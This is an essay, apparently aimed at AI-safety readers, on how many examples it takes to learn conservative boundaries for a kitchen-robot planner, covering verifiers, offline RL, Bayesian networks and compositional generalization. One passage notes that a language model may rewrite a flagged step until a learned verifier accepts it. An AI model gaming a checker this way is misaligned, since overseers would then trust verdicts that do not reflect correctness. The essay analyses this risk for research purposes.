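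Gold's theorem by itself is weak evidence that a conservative boundary needs too many examples. The theorem is about learners that must find exactly the right language, while a conservative boundary only has to avoid false acceptances and keep false refusals rare. A robot meets this standard after about 30 approved plans if it never stirs more often than the cook has, even though it may never identify the rule.

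Regular languages are hard to learn on these more lenient terms too, for a different reason. Any finite list of plans is a regular language, so the smallest regular language that contains the approved plans is the list itself. Restricting the device's memory doesn't help much. With 50 possible actions, a device with 22 memory states can accept every plan except one particular 20-step plan, by counting how far a plan has matched the forbidden one, so any unseen 20-step plan might be the forbidden one. If the robot also had rejected plans, about 34,200 random plans, each labelled approved or rejected, would be enough to learn any rule that such a device can follow, with 10% average error and 95% confidence.

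### Learning to check reasoning

Checking step-by-step reasoning is a similar problem, because whether a step is legitimate can depend on everything before it. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many examples it takes to learn a verifier. A verifier is a program that reads a problem and the reasoning so far, then accepts or rejects the latest step. It accepts a complete solution if it accepts every step. Balcan and colleagues assume that a known class H contains a perfect verifier, and they note that their framework also covers plans.

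The easiest goal is to judge random solutions correctly most of the time. The learner sees correct and faulty solutions, with the first error marked in each faulty one. For a finite class of |H| verifiers, the usual ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough. For infinite classes, the number of examples grows with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the solution's length, so longer solutions require few extra examples.

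This guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the examples. If a verifier's feedback to a language model marks the seventh step as wrong, the model may rewrite that step until the verifier accepts it. A low error rate on random solutions is then weak evidence that the accepted solution is correct, for the same reason that average accuracy is a poor measure of any rule that an optimiser searches against.

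Balcan and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal: for most problems, the verifier must accept no faulty solution, wherever it comes from. This needs few examples if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, because any deviation must then be wrong. A problem with one correct plan of 20 steps and 50 possible actions at each step yields 980 rejected examples without extra labelling. The formula for the easiest goal also gives the number of problems needed here, but the verifier rejects any good solution that its teacher would not have produced.

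There are many good ways to make lunch, but a kitchen robot sees only one at a time. For this case, Balcan and colleagues use the closure, but the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to |H| rather than log |H|.

The proof divides all possible plans into |H| blocks, and each verifier in the class rejects exactly one block. If the learner has seen at most |H|/4 approved plans, at least three quarters of the blocks are new to it. To accept half of the good plans, it must accept plans from at least a third of the new blocks. Any new block could be the forbidden one, so the learner accepts a forbidden plan with probability at least one third. With a million verifiers, 168 labelled examples are enough for the easiest goal at 10% error and 95% confidence. In this setting, even 250,000 approved plans can leave a one-in-three risk of accepting a forbidden plan.

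There can be as many blocks as plans, in which case the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For 50 actions and 20 steps, it is more than 2 × 10³³.

An intersection-closed class of verifiers avoids this problem. In such a class, for any two verifiers, the verifier that accepts only what both accept is also in the class. The class in the blocks example is not intersection-closed, because combining two of its verifiers this way gives one that rejects two blocks. When a class is intersection-closed, the closure is one of its |H| verifiers. Balcan and colleagues show that a number of examples proportional to ln(|H|/δ)/(ηε) is then enough for this verifier to accept at least a fraction 1 − η of the correct solutions on all but a fraction ε of problems.

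One of their examples has n axioms, and an unknown subset of them is legitimate. There are 2ⁿ possible verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. In another of their examples, a solution is a path through a network of points, and the learner allows every link it has seen in an approved path. If the points are actions, these links are the allowed pairs from the kitchen. With η and ε both at 10%, the same calculation gives about 174,000 approved plans, ten times the earlier figure, because the robot now has to do well on nearly every kind of request instead of on average.

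The points could also be the positions in a sliding-tile puzzle, as Balcan and colleagues suggest. But the 15-tile version has about 10¹³ reachable positions, so learning the allowed links one at a time would be impractical. An intersection-closed class can also be large. The class of all possible sets of plans is intersection-closed, and the closure of the approved plans in that class is just the list of those plans.

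### Allowing one false acceptance

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, counts the mistakes of a verifier that learns while in use. The verifier judges an arbitrary sequence of solutions, which may depend on its earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step.

With a million candidate verifiers, following the majority of those that still fit leads to at most about 20 mistakes. If the verifier must never make a false acceptance, it can make up to 999,999 mistakes, all of them false refusals. The general bound implies that allowing one false acceptance reduces the maximum to at most 1,413 mistakes in total, and allowing two, to at most 181.

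A single false acceptance can identify the right rule at once, as it does when each candidate rule forbids one different step. Risking one is reasonable when the verifier checks algebra, but not when a robot is cooking and a false acceptance could poison someone.

Checking every step also keeps failures from compounding over a long plan. A generator that finds an acceptable next step half the time completes a 20-step plan without error about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries after each rejection, the generator proposes about 40 steps on average to complete the plan. This assumes that the generator has the same chance of success at every step, whichever acceptable steps came before.

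However, the verifier may have to learn from its own interaction with the generator. Balcan and colleagues show that learning only from records of an expert judging the generator can raise the rate of false acceptances by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. In their hard case, the learned verifier wrongly refuses a step, and the generator responds by moving to a situation that is rare in the expert's records and contains a hidden faulty step.

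### Scores that add up over many steps

People might judge a plan by its predicted total score, such as the amount of contamination it causes, instead of forbidding combinations. Researchers study such totals in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to collect as much reward as possible. In the offline version, the learner has a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward over H steps.

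Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating the value of a policy can take a very large number of records, even when a short list of features determines the values exactly. They assume that the value of any action under any policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the records cover all the features as evenly as possible. A modest number of records is then enough for a single step, but H steps can require a number proportional to (d/2) to the power H.

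In an example with 8 features and 20 steps, each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and one of the two available actions always leads to the next special state. The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features, so its value is twice an ordinary state's value for that action. The ordinary state's value for that action equals the value of the next special state. The special state's value therefore doubles with each step back from the end, and over 20 steps a small difference at the end grows about a millionfold.

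In the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with almost equal probability. If the average reward is zero, the value of the whole plan is 0, and if the average is about one millionth, the value is 1. The records contain only ordinary states, so the learner has to detect this difference by averaging random rewards. This takes on the order of 4²⁰ records, or about a trillion.

This happens in a world with only 100 states and two actions. A single record of the special state at the start would distinguish the two cases, since the reward there is 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. The records cover every feature, but they miss the states the plan passes through.

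This doesn't contradict the figure of 17,400 plans for forbidden pairs. A pair is either present in an approved plan or absent, so there is no estimate whose error could grow from step to step. But the construction shows that a short list of relevant features is not enough by itself to keep the number of examples small.

Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that remove the exponential growth. One is that the plan stays close to the recorded states. In their bound, each step has a factor C, which measures how much more the plan relies on some combination of features than the records do. The number of records needed grows with the square of the product of these factors. Over 20 steps, C = 1.1 multiplies that number by about 45, and C = 2 by about a trillion. A conservative boundary that keeps plans near approved ones helps keep these factors small.

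The other condition is completeness. It requires that whenever the score for the next step is a weighted sum of the features, the expected total calculated one step earlier is also a weighted sum of the features. In the construction with special states, this holds for the true values but not for other scores, so having features that can express the true values isn't enough.

### What later work requires of the records

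Choosing the records more freely doesn't remove the problem. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a stronger result by Zanette, which gives a similar exponential lower bound for any distribution of records.

Covering the states, and not just their features, is also insufficient in general. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Foster and colleagues found two cases where it was not enough, even though the learner's candidate functions included the exact values of every policy.

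A learner can need fewer records when each one covers a whole plan rather than a single step. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves that a manageable number of records is enough if three conditions hold: the features give the values of all policies, the records cover the states and actions well, and each record is a complete run by a single policy. If the records are separate steps instead, no learner can guarantee learning from a manageable number of them. The result doesn't establish whether the computation can be done in a reasonable time.

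A careful cook avoids many states, so the cook's records are unlikely to cover all of them well. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) compares results for records that cover only part of what is possible. Given completeness, such records are enough to learn a good policy when scores are weighted sums of features, but not when the scoring functions are more general.

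| What the learner can represent | What the records contain | Enough to avoid exponential growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Values of all policies, as weighted sums | Separate steps that cover all features | No |
| Values of all policies, as weighted sums | Separate steps that cover states and actions well | No |
| Values of all policies, as weighted sums | Complete runs that cover states and actions well | Yes |
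| Best policy's values, as weighted sums, with completeness | Partial coverage | Yes |
| Best policy's values, as general functions, with completeness | Partial coverage | No |

A robot that learns from one cook has records of complete runs, but they cover only what that cook does. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists as unsolved a version of this case in which the features give the values of all policies and the records are complete runs that cover one good policy. It conjectures that a manageable number of runs is enough, but nobody had proved this by then.

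## Probability models that split a state into parts

A conservative boundary can also come from a probability model. The robot fits the model to the approved meals and accepts a new meal if its probability under the model is high enough. This suits a cook who sometimes approves a meal by mistake, because one odd approval barely changes the probabilities. But halving the error of a smooth density estimate in thirty dimensions may take about 131,000 times as many examples. This factor is much smaller if the model is built from parts that each involve only a few facts.

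### 240 numbers instead of a billion

A table with a separate probability for every state of 30 yes/no facts has just over a billion entries. A Bayesian network avoids this table by using conditional independence. For example, hot washing water makes a clean board more likely, and a clean board makes a safe salad more likely. But if the robot already knows whether the board is clean, the water temperature may not help it predict whether the salad is safe. In that case, water temperature and salad safety are conditionally independent given whether the board is clean.

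A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run to each fact from the facts it directly depends on, called its parents. The arrows can't form a loop. To get the probability of a whole state, the robot multiplies one probability for each fact:

P(state) = P(fact 1 given its parents) × … × P(fact 30 given its parents).

Three parents have 8 combinations of values, and for each combination the model needs one number, the probability that the fact is true. Thirty facts with at most three parents each therefore need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

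### Learning the numbers

If a designer supplies the diagram, the robot can learn the numbers by counting. For each combination of the parents' values, it counts how often the fact was true in the approved meals with that combination. The method in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) adds one to both the true count and the false count, so if the fact was true in s of m meals, the estimate is (s + 1)/(m + 2), which is never exactly 0 or 1.

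*Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) shows that about 2^d × n/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a model of n facts with at most d parents each to within error ε, and that no method can do much better. ε is the total variation error, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of states. For 30 facts with at most three parents each and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 24,000 approved meals, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

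*Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) gives a bound that includes the logarithmic factors. At 95% confidence, and still leaving out the constant, the bound is about 890,000 meals. For a single table with 2³⁰ entries, it is about 7 trillion meals. Doubling the number of facts, or allowing each fact one more parent, only slightly more than doubles the 890,000.

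### Where to set the threshold

Accepting a meal whenever its overall probability is above some threshold works badly when there are many facts. Suppose 29 harmless facts each take their usual value in 90% of meals, independently, and the thirtieth fact is "contains ricin", which was false in all 24,000 approved meals. The model gives ricin a probability of 1/24,002. A meal that contains ricin but is otherwise usual then has a probability of about 2 in a million. A safe meal with five unusual facts has a lower probability, about 0.8 in a million, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the meal with ricin.

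A threshold that rejects the most usual meal with ricin added also rejects about 16% of ordinary meals, because the overall probability doesn't distinguish between one fact that never happens and several that each happen fairly often.

A better rule checks each factor separately. For instance, the robot could accept a meal only if every fact has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 given its parents. Ricin fails this test and every unusual but harmless fact passes, so the robot accepts all the ordinary meals in the example. One mistaken approval of a meal with ricin would raise ricin's estimated probability only to 2 in 24,002, which is still below the threshold. When the robot learned by crossing out conditions, the same mistake would have permanently removed the ricin condition.

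### Finding the diagram

If nobody knows which facts depend on which, the robot has to learn the diagram too. *Testing Bayesian Networks* suggests fitting a model to every possible diagram, then running a tournament that compares the fitted models against the data and is likely to select one nearly as good as the best.

With 30 facts and at most three parents each, there are fewer than 4,090³⁰ diagrams, or about 10¹⁰⁸. The number of examples the tournament needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of diagrams. The version *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* uses would need about 25,000 approved meals to select, with 95% confidence, a model whose error is at most 0.2 more than three times the best candidate's error. Fitting the candidates requires additional meals.

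The robot can't run the tournament, because no computer can fit 10¹⁰⁸ models. A more practical approach is to score each diagram by how well it fits the data. *Incorporating Type II Error Probabilities from Independence Tests into Score-Based Learning* (2015) explains that this score is a sum with one term for each fact and its parents. If each fact has at most three parents, each term involves at most four facts, and there are only about 32,000 such groups. Once the robot estimates the terms for these groups, it can score any diagram, although it still has to search for a good one.

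A learner may score well by matching the true probabilities closely, yet still leave out an arrow in the diagram that matters only in rare states. *Information-theoretic limits of Bayesian network structure learning* (2016) distinguishes results about matching the true probabilities from results about recovering the true diagram.

### Graph resilience

A variable such as temperature can take infinitely many values, so the robot can't count combinations. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* assumes that the density doesn't change too steeply and that a known graph shows which variables are directly linked. If every path between two variables in the graph passes through a third, the two are independent once the third is known.

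The graph resilience, r, determines the effective dimension. It is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every variable from the graph, where each round removes one variable from every connected piece.

Suppose the robot measures the temperature of a stew 30 times as it cools, and each temperature depends directly only on the one before. The graph is then a chain. Removing a temperature near the middle leaves two shorter chains, and removing the middle of each leaves four. After five rounds nothing is left, so r = 5. If 29 variables instead depend only on one central variable, the first round removes the centre and the second removes the other 29 together, so r = 2. If all 30 variables are linked to each other, each round removes only one, so r = 30.

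The number of rounds affects how compactly the robot can describe the density. Suppose it divides each temperature's range into b intervals. For a chain, it can record how often the middle temperature falls in each interval, then describe the two halves separately for each of these b cases. Each further round multiplies the number of cases by b, so for d variables and r rounds, the size of the description grows in proportion to d × b^r instead of b^d. For 30 temperatures, 10 intervals and 5 rounds, this is 3 million instead of 10³⁰.

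With n examples, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(r + 2)), up to logarithmic factors, instead of the n^(−1/(d + 2)) rate without the graph's structure. For the chain, halving the error takes 128 times as many examples, compared with about 4.3 billion times without the graph. The rate stays the same even if the learner knows the resilience but not the graph.

The number of examples can still be enormous. For an error of 0.1 and a maximum slope of 1, the paper's bound gives about 18 million examples for 30 variables with one at the centre, and about 7 trillion for the chain, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Without structure, the figure is about 2 × 10⁷⁶. These are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough.

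### The largest linked group

In *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) make a stronger assumption and get a smaller effective dimension, the size of the largest clique instead of the resilience. A clique is a group of variables that are all directly linked to each other. In a chain, the largest clique has two variables however long the chain is, so halving the error takes only 16 times as many examples.

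Their method for reaching this rate is too slow to run in practice. They also prove a slower rate for neural networks, at which halving the error for a chain takes 64 times as many examples. For photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, they suggest it is realistic to link each pixel only to those up to two steps away, which reduces the effective dimension from 1,024 to 9. Their evidence comes partly from plots of 100 photographs, in which distant pixels show little correlation once the value of a pixel in between is fixed. This supports the assumption for ordinary photographs, but 100 examples can't rule out links that matter only in rare ones.

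The stronger assumption is that every state has a positive density. This is awkward for a conservative boundary because the theorem then doesn't apply when a whole region is forbidden. For example, if the cook never serves chicken with a core temperature of 40 °C, the density of approved meals is zero at that temperature. The theorem about resilience doesn't need this assumption.

### Scores built from small parts

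Structure also helps a learner that predicts a number instead of a density. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) studies functions that can be computed in several steps, each combining only a few inputs. For example, a robot might predict the bacteria count in a meal from 30 measurements. One step could combine the rice's temperature with the time it stood out, another could combine the chicken's temperature with its cooking time, and later steps could combine the results.

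The learner sees examples with noisy scores. Suppose each part of step i takes at most tᵢ inputs and has smoothness βᵢ. The squared error then shrinks at the slowest of the rates

n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here βᵢ* is the smoothness of step i multiplied by the smoothness of every later step that is below 1. The unstructured rate is n^(−2β/(2β + d)), where d counts all the inputs. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no method can beat the structured rate by more than a constant factor, as long as no part takes more inputs than any earlier step had.

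If 30 measurements combine two at a time and every step has smoothness 2, cutting the typical prediction error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many examples. Without this pairwise structure, it takes 10¹⁷ times as many. The constants in the theorem can depend on the number of measurements, so these figures describe how fast the error shrinks as examples are added, not the total number the robot needs.

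A rough step slows learning. If the last step has smoothness ½, like a square root near zero, a tenfold improvement takes a million times as many examples. A yes/no verdict that switches suddenly at 75 °C is not covered, although a score that rises steeply but continuously can be. A very smooth step can take many inputs without slowing learning. For instance, a sum of 30 separate functions of one variable can be learned at the same rate as one such function.

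The learner also has to be able to use the structure. Schmidt-Hieber shows that a standard method using wavelets, which builds functions from fixed localised waves, can learn almost as slowly as if there were no structure, even when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs. Neural networks can reach the faster rate if training fits the data nearly as well as possible, but whether training achieves that fit is a separate question.

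The other limitation for a conservative boundary is that someone has to supply scores. If the laboratory tests only approved meals, the theorem limits the average error on meals like those but not on dangerous ones.

### Factors without a known graph

Two recent results concern diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by gradually removing the noise. *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the density is a product of factors, each involving only a few variables. If the largest factor involves k variables, the total variation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + k)), up to logarithmic factors, even if the learner doesn't know what the factors are.

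*Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (Fan, Gu and Li, 2025) proves the same rate for ordinary fully connected networks. Kwon and colleagues, who had used a specially designed network, acknowledge that their results show no distinct theoretical advantage for it.

The proofs are hard because noise breaks the factorization. If two temperatures are linked only through a third, they are independent given the third's exact value, but not given a noisy reading of it. Fan and colleagues show that the network can still represent the required function, by building it from parts that either take few inputs or are extremely smooth.

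The table compares the results for 30 variables in a chain with β = 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in each row shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + s)), where s is that row's effective dimension.

| Structure used | Effective dimension | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 4.3 billion times |
| Graph resilience | 5 | 128 times |
| Largest clique, with positive density everywhere | 2 | 16 times |
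| Largest factor, with density above a positive minimum | 2 | 16 times |

These measures differ much more if every pair of variables may interact. The graph then links every variable to every other, so both the resilience and the largest clique are 30. But the density can be a product of factors with two variables each, so its interaction order is 2 and halving the error still takes 16 times as many examples. A designer therefore has to guess only how many variables can interact at once, not which pairs interact.

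Diffusion models are awkward as boundaries because they produce examples and don't directly give a probability that the robot could compare with a threshold. Fan and colleagues also assume that the density stays above a positive minimum throughout the space, which again rules out forbidden regions.

### Bleach and vinegar in one bucket

Suppose the robot learns from approved cleaning jobs. The bucket contains bleach in 1% of them and vinegar in 1%, but never both, because mixing them releases chlorine gas. If the model treats the two products as independent, it gives the mixture a probability of 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But the robot checks only that each product separately has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, so it accepts a bucket that contains both.

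Any factorised model accepts combinations that were not in its training data, which is why it can learn from few examples. If a model is trained on 24,000 examples and accepts a million states, at most 2.4% of those states were in its training data. It accepts the rest because their parts occurred separately. Accepting a new combination is right for lavender soap and a blue sponge but dangerous for bleach and vinegar. Without a link between the parts, the model treats both pairs the same way.

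The approved jobs contain evidence against the mixture, but it accumulates slowly. If the products were independent, the robot would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no bucket with both in 1,000 jobs. That chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 jobs.

A program that learns the diagram may also leave the link out. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) analyses a common score, based on minimum description length, that penalises complicated diagrams. In its usual form, each extra number in the model must improve the total log-probability of the data by at least half the natural logarithm of the number of examples. The link between bleach and vinegar improves it by only about 0.0001 per job, so on average it meets this threshold after about 54,000 jobs. Someone who knows some chemistry could add the link before the first job.

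Even with the link, the robot may accept the mixture because of how it estimates probabilities. In 24,000 jobs it sees about 240 buckets with bleach, none of which contains vinegar. If it adds one to each count, it estimates a probability of 1/242, or 0.4%, that a bucket with bleach also contains vinegar, which passes the test. If only 10 buckets had contained bleach, the estimate would be 1/12, or 8%. This way of counting keeps the average error low, but it isn't conservative, because the robot would add vinegar to bleach more readily when it had seen fewer buckets with bleach.

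A more cautious robot would refuse any combination of a fact and its parents that it has never seen. This is the earlier closure, restricted to the groups in the diagram. With a known diagram and three parents, the robot has to check 30 groups of four facts. About 3,400 approved examples are enough for at most 10% false refusals with 95% confidence, compared with 3.3 million for arbitrary groups of four. The robot avoids every false acceptance if every approval is correct and each true condition fits inside one of the groups, so the diagram has to include the dangerous interactions. Unlike the less cautious robot, it cannot tolerate mistaken approvals.

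### Why a good average can hide a dangerous state

Most of the sample bounds for Bayesian networks come from a bound on the average error in log-probability, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution of approved examples and Q is the model, it is

KL(P, Q) = the sum over all states x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence weights each state by how often it really occurs, so a state that never occurs among approved examples contributes zero, whatever probability the model gives it. In the cleaning example, leaving out the link raises the probability of the mixture from zero to 1 in 10,000, but the divergence is only about 0.0001.

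The divergence limits the total probability outside the approved states, because any probability the model puts there is missing from the states that occur. If this total is η, the divergence is at least −ln(1 − η). A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the total to about 1%.

Some guarantees limit only the average divergence per fact. *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity* (2012) shows that, with a fixed number of parents, the number of examples needed for such a guarantee doesn't depend on the number of facts. But a divergence of 0.01 per fact adds up to 0.3 for 30 facts, which allows up to 26% of the model's probability to lie outside the approved states. For 1,000 facts, the total is 10, which allows almost all of the probability to lie outside them.

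Even 1% of a model's probability is too much to put on bad states if it all falls on a single state. Suppose the cook's meals are spread evenly over 2²⁰ states, so each has a probability of about one in a million. A model can give 1% to one poisoned meal and still have a divergence of only about 0.01. The poisoned meal is then about 10,000 times as likely under the model as any approved meal, so any threshold low enough to accept ordinary meals also accepts the poisoned one.

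To rule this out from the average error alone, the robot would have to reduce the divergence to about one in a million. With 240 numbers to learn, this takes roughly 250 million examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Each additional harmless fact that is true in half of all meals halves the probability of an ordinary meal, and so at least doubles the number of examples needed. A guarantee about average log-probability therefore makes the number of examples grow exponentially again, even though the model remains small. A robot can avoid this by checking every factor separately, but only if the factors include the dangerous interactions.

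## Whether trained networks find the structure

A probability model needs few examples only if it has the right parts, which a designer may have to supply. A large neural network may not need this help, because after learning from billions of sentences or images, it probably represents rawness, allergies and poison in some form before it sees any of the cook's meals. It would then need the approved meals only to learn which of these concepts matter.

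### Choosing among concepts a network already has

Suppose a network has a million yes/no concepts and the cook's rule requires a handful of them. The robot can cross out any concept that an approved meal lacks, just as it crossed out conditions. If each irrelevant concept is missing from half of ordinary meals, 25 approved meals are enough to eliminate all the irrelevant concepts with 95% confidence. If each is missing from only 1% of meals, it takes about 1,700. Every approved meal is free of ricin, so the robot keeps the concept "free of ricin".

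The alignment researcher John Wentworth has given a reason to expect trained networks to contain the right concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects elsewhere. The hypothesis also says that people's everyday concepts are roughly these summaries, and that very different learners should arrive at the same ones because they learn about the same world. For example, a chicken breast contains about 10²⁵ atoms, but whether it makes a guest ill depends mostly on a few things, such as whether it got hot enough for long enough. Any learner that predicts guests' health well would probably have something like the concept "cooked through".

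The exponential argument assumes that any set of states may be the concept. If the hypothesis is right, that assumption is badly wrong for concepts like this one. But the hypothesis is a conjecture about concepts that help to predict the world, so it gives less support to standards that predict very little, such as one cook's dislike of serving fish on red plates. Two learners can also agree about ordinary chicken while disagreeing about strange objects that neither has seen.

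### What a compressed description leaves out

Taylor and colleagues discuss a similar plan for conservative concepts. A program would find the important features of the approved examples, and the system would create new objects that resemble those examples only in these features. One such program is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. They warn that an autoencoder may have adversarial examples, weird objects that it treats as matching the training data.

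If a code of 10 yes/no values has to describe states of 30 yes/no facts, each code stands for about a million states on average. Training on ordinary meals does not penalize the network for giving dangerous states the same codes as safe ones. If none of the meals contained ricin, a code that leaves out ricin still reconstructs all of them perfectly, and a meal with ricin can then have exactly the same code as an approved meal. Crossing out conditions would lead to a rule that rejects the meal with ricin, because a fact that never varies in the examples stays in the rule.

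In this example, comparing the rebuilt meal with the original would reveal the ricin, since the rebuilt meal has none. Taylor and colleagues think that good anomaly detection might reduce the problem. Broad training also helps, because training on text about ricin can lead a network to represent it even if no approved meal contained any. The objection still applies to anything missing from both the approved meals and the broad training data.

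### Combining known modules

A network might have all the right concepts and still fail when they occur in a new combination. Researchers check for this by training a network on some combinations of familiar parts and testing it on the rest.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built artificial tasks from a set of modules. Each task mixes a few modules into a function that turns inputs into outputs. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three, and each module can have one of six strengths. An ordinary network received a description of a task and an input, and had to predict the output.

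Redhardt and colleagues held back up to 99.9% of the tasks from training. Performance on the held-back tasks improved with larger families of tasks and larger networks. The number of training tasks needed to explain 95% of the variation in the held-back outputs grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks explained 95% to 100% of that variation, whether the task was described by a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples.

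One possible reason is that a general solution needs fewer neurons than memorising the tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can handle every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising the tasks would take exponentially many. However, they prove only that the general solution exists, and no one has yet established when training is guaranteed to find it.

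The choice of training tasks also mattered. The network failed if a module never appeared in training, or if the modules formed separate groups that never mixed. In the second case, several families of tasks produce identical training data, so no learner could tell which is correct. Performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common. This is a bad sign for a safety boundary, since the robot may need to handle a rare allergy correctly.

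### How many combinations each colour needs

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. Each property has n possible values, giving n² combinations, and each value appears in k training combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks saw six of the nine combinations in training and reached close to 100% accuracy on them. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% for some properties, although in every data set it fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one property.

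More images of the same combinations barely helped. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations even with four times as many images. This is understandable, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, the network can't learn which property the label "red" refers to, however many such images it is trained on.

Training on more varied combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy was 60% to 80% when training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the grid, and above 90% on most data sets when it covered more. The networks that generalised best had also learned features that add together, so their internal representation of a red square, for example, was roughly a "red" part plus a "square" part.

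Uselis and colleagues prove that if features add up perfectly and meet a condition on how independent they are, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. This works because the description of a red square equals that of a red circle, plus that of a blue square, minus that of a blue circle. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 combinations could therefore be enough to classify all 10,000.

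Large pretrained networks find the structure only in part. Uselis and colleagues applied this method to CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. In every data set, the best network identified at least one property more than 90% of the time from two combinations per value, but no network did so for every property. CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. Both did better than a network without earlier training, and both still improved with more combinations. Broad training therefore reduces the number of examples needed, by an amount that depends on the concept.

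*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on diffusion models that draw simple objects on request. The table shows how often one property was correct in the drawing when the requested combination of properties was new.

| Properties combined | Property scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
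| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

In the last row, most of the drawings contained objects that touched and merged into one.

The number of colours seen with each shape may matter more than the share of all combinations seen. In another experiment, Sethi and colleagues used 4 or 8 shapes and 8 or 16 colours, with about 15,000 training images in each case. Accuracy on new combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours, between 59% and 100% when it appeared in four, and 100% when it appeared in six or more. If six colours per shape were still enough with more shapes and colours, the number of combinations needed would grow in proportion to the number of shapes rather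 than the total number of possible combinations. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, that would be 600 combinations out of 10,000. This extrapolates from small grids with two properties, and a kitchen may have 30 properties.

None of these drawing and recognition tests includes a forbidden combination. A drawing is correct if each requested property is right, so a network gets the best score by treating every new combination of familiar parts as acceptable. A network that does this would accept a bucket of bleach and vinegar as well as lavender soap and a blue sponge. Success on these tests suggests that a boundary built on the network would make few false refusals, but it is not evidence that the boundary would make few false acceptances.

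### Rules within rules

Many plans have parts within parts. A banquet has courses, each course has dishes, and each dish has steps. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of structure with an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Each symbol can expand in m different ways.

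A network can learn such a grammar by detecting which expansions are interchangeable. If two versions of a sauce always appear beside the same dishes, the network can treat them as one sauce and then learn patterns among sauces and dishes. These patterns are weaker at each higher level, so detecting them takes m times as many examples. The number of training strings needed is therefore proportional to v × m^(L+1), where v is the number of symbols at each level. When Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on the grammar, the number of strings needed grew with m as predicted.

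A grammar with v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5 generates about 7 × 10¹⁹ valid strings of 32 symbols. The formula gives about 65,000 training strings, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the string length to 64 raises the number of valid strings to about 10³⁹ but only quadruples the number of training strings. The number of training strings therefore grows as a power of the string length, not exponentially.

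But in the experiments that measured how this number depends on m, it was the number of examples at which half of the strings the network generated obeyed the highest rule. A robot that met only this standard could break a rule in half of its plans. Networks also learn the local rules first. After training on about a billion word fragments of web text, one model put words together correctly over short stretches but failed to write coherent sentences. With ten billion, its text stayed coherent for longer. A planner with too few examples would probably make similar mistakes, such as a plan in which each step follows sensibly from the last but the chicken is served raw.

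### Sequences of operations

In the tests closest to plans, a network must apply several operations in order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small language models on sequences of two to six operations on short strings of letters. In one set of tests, each operation replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table. They trained the models on 80% of the possible sequences and tested them on the rest.

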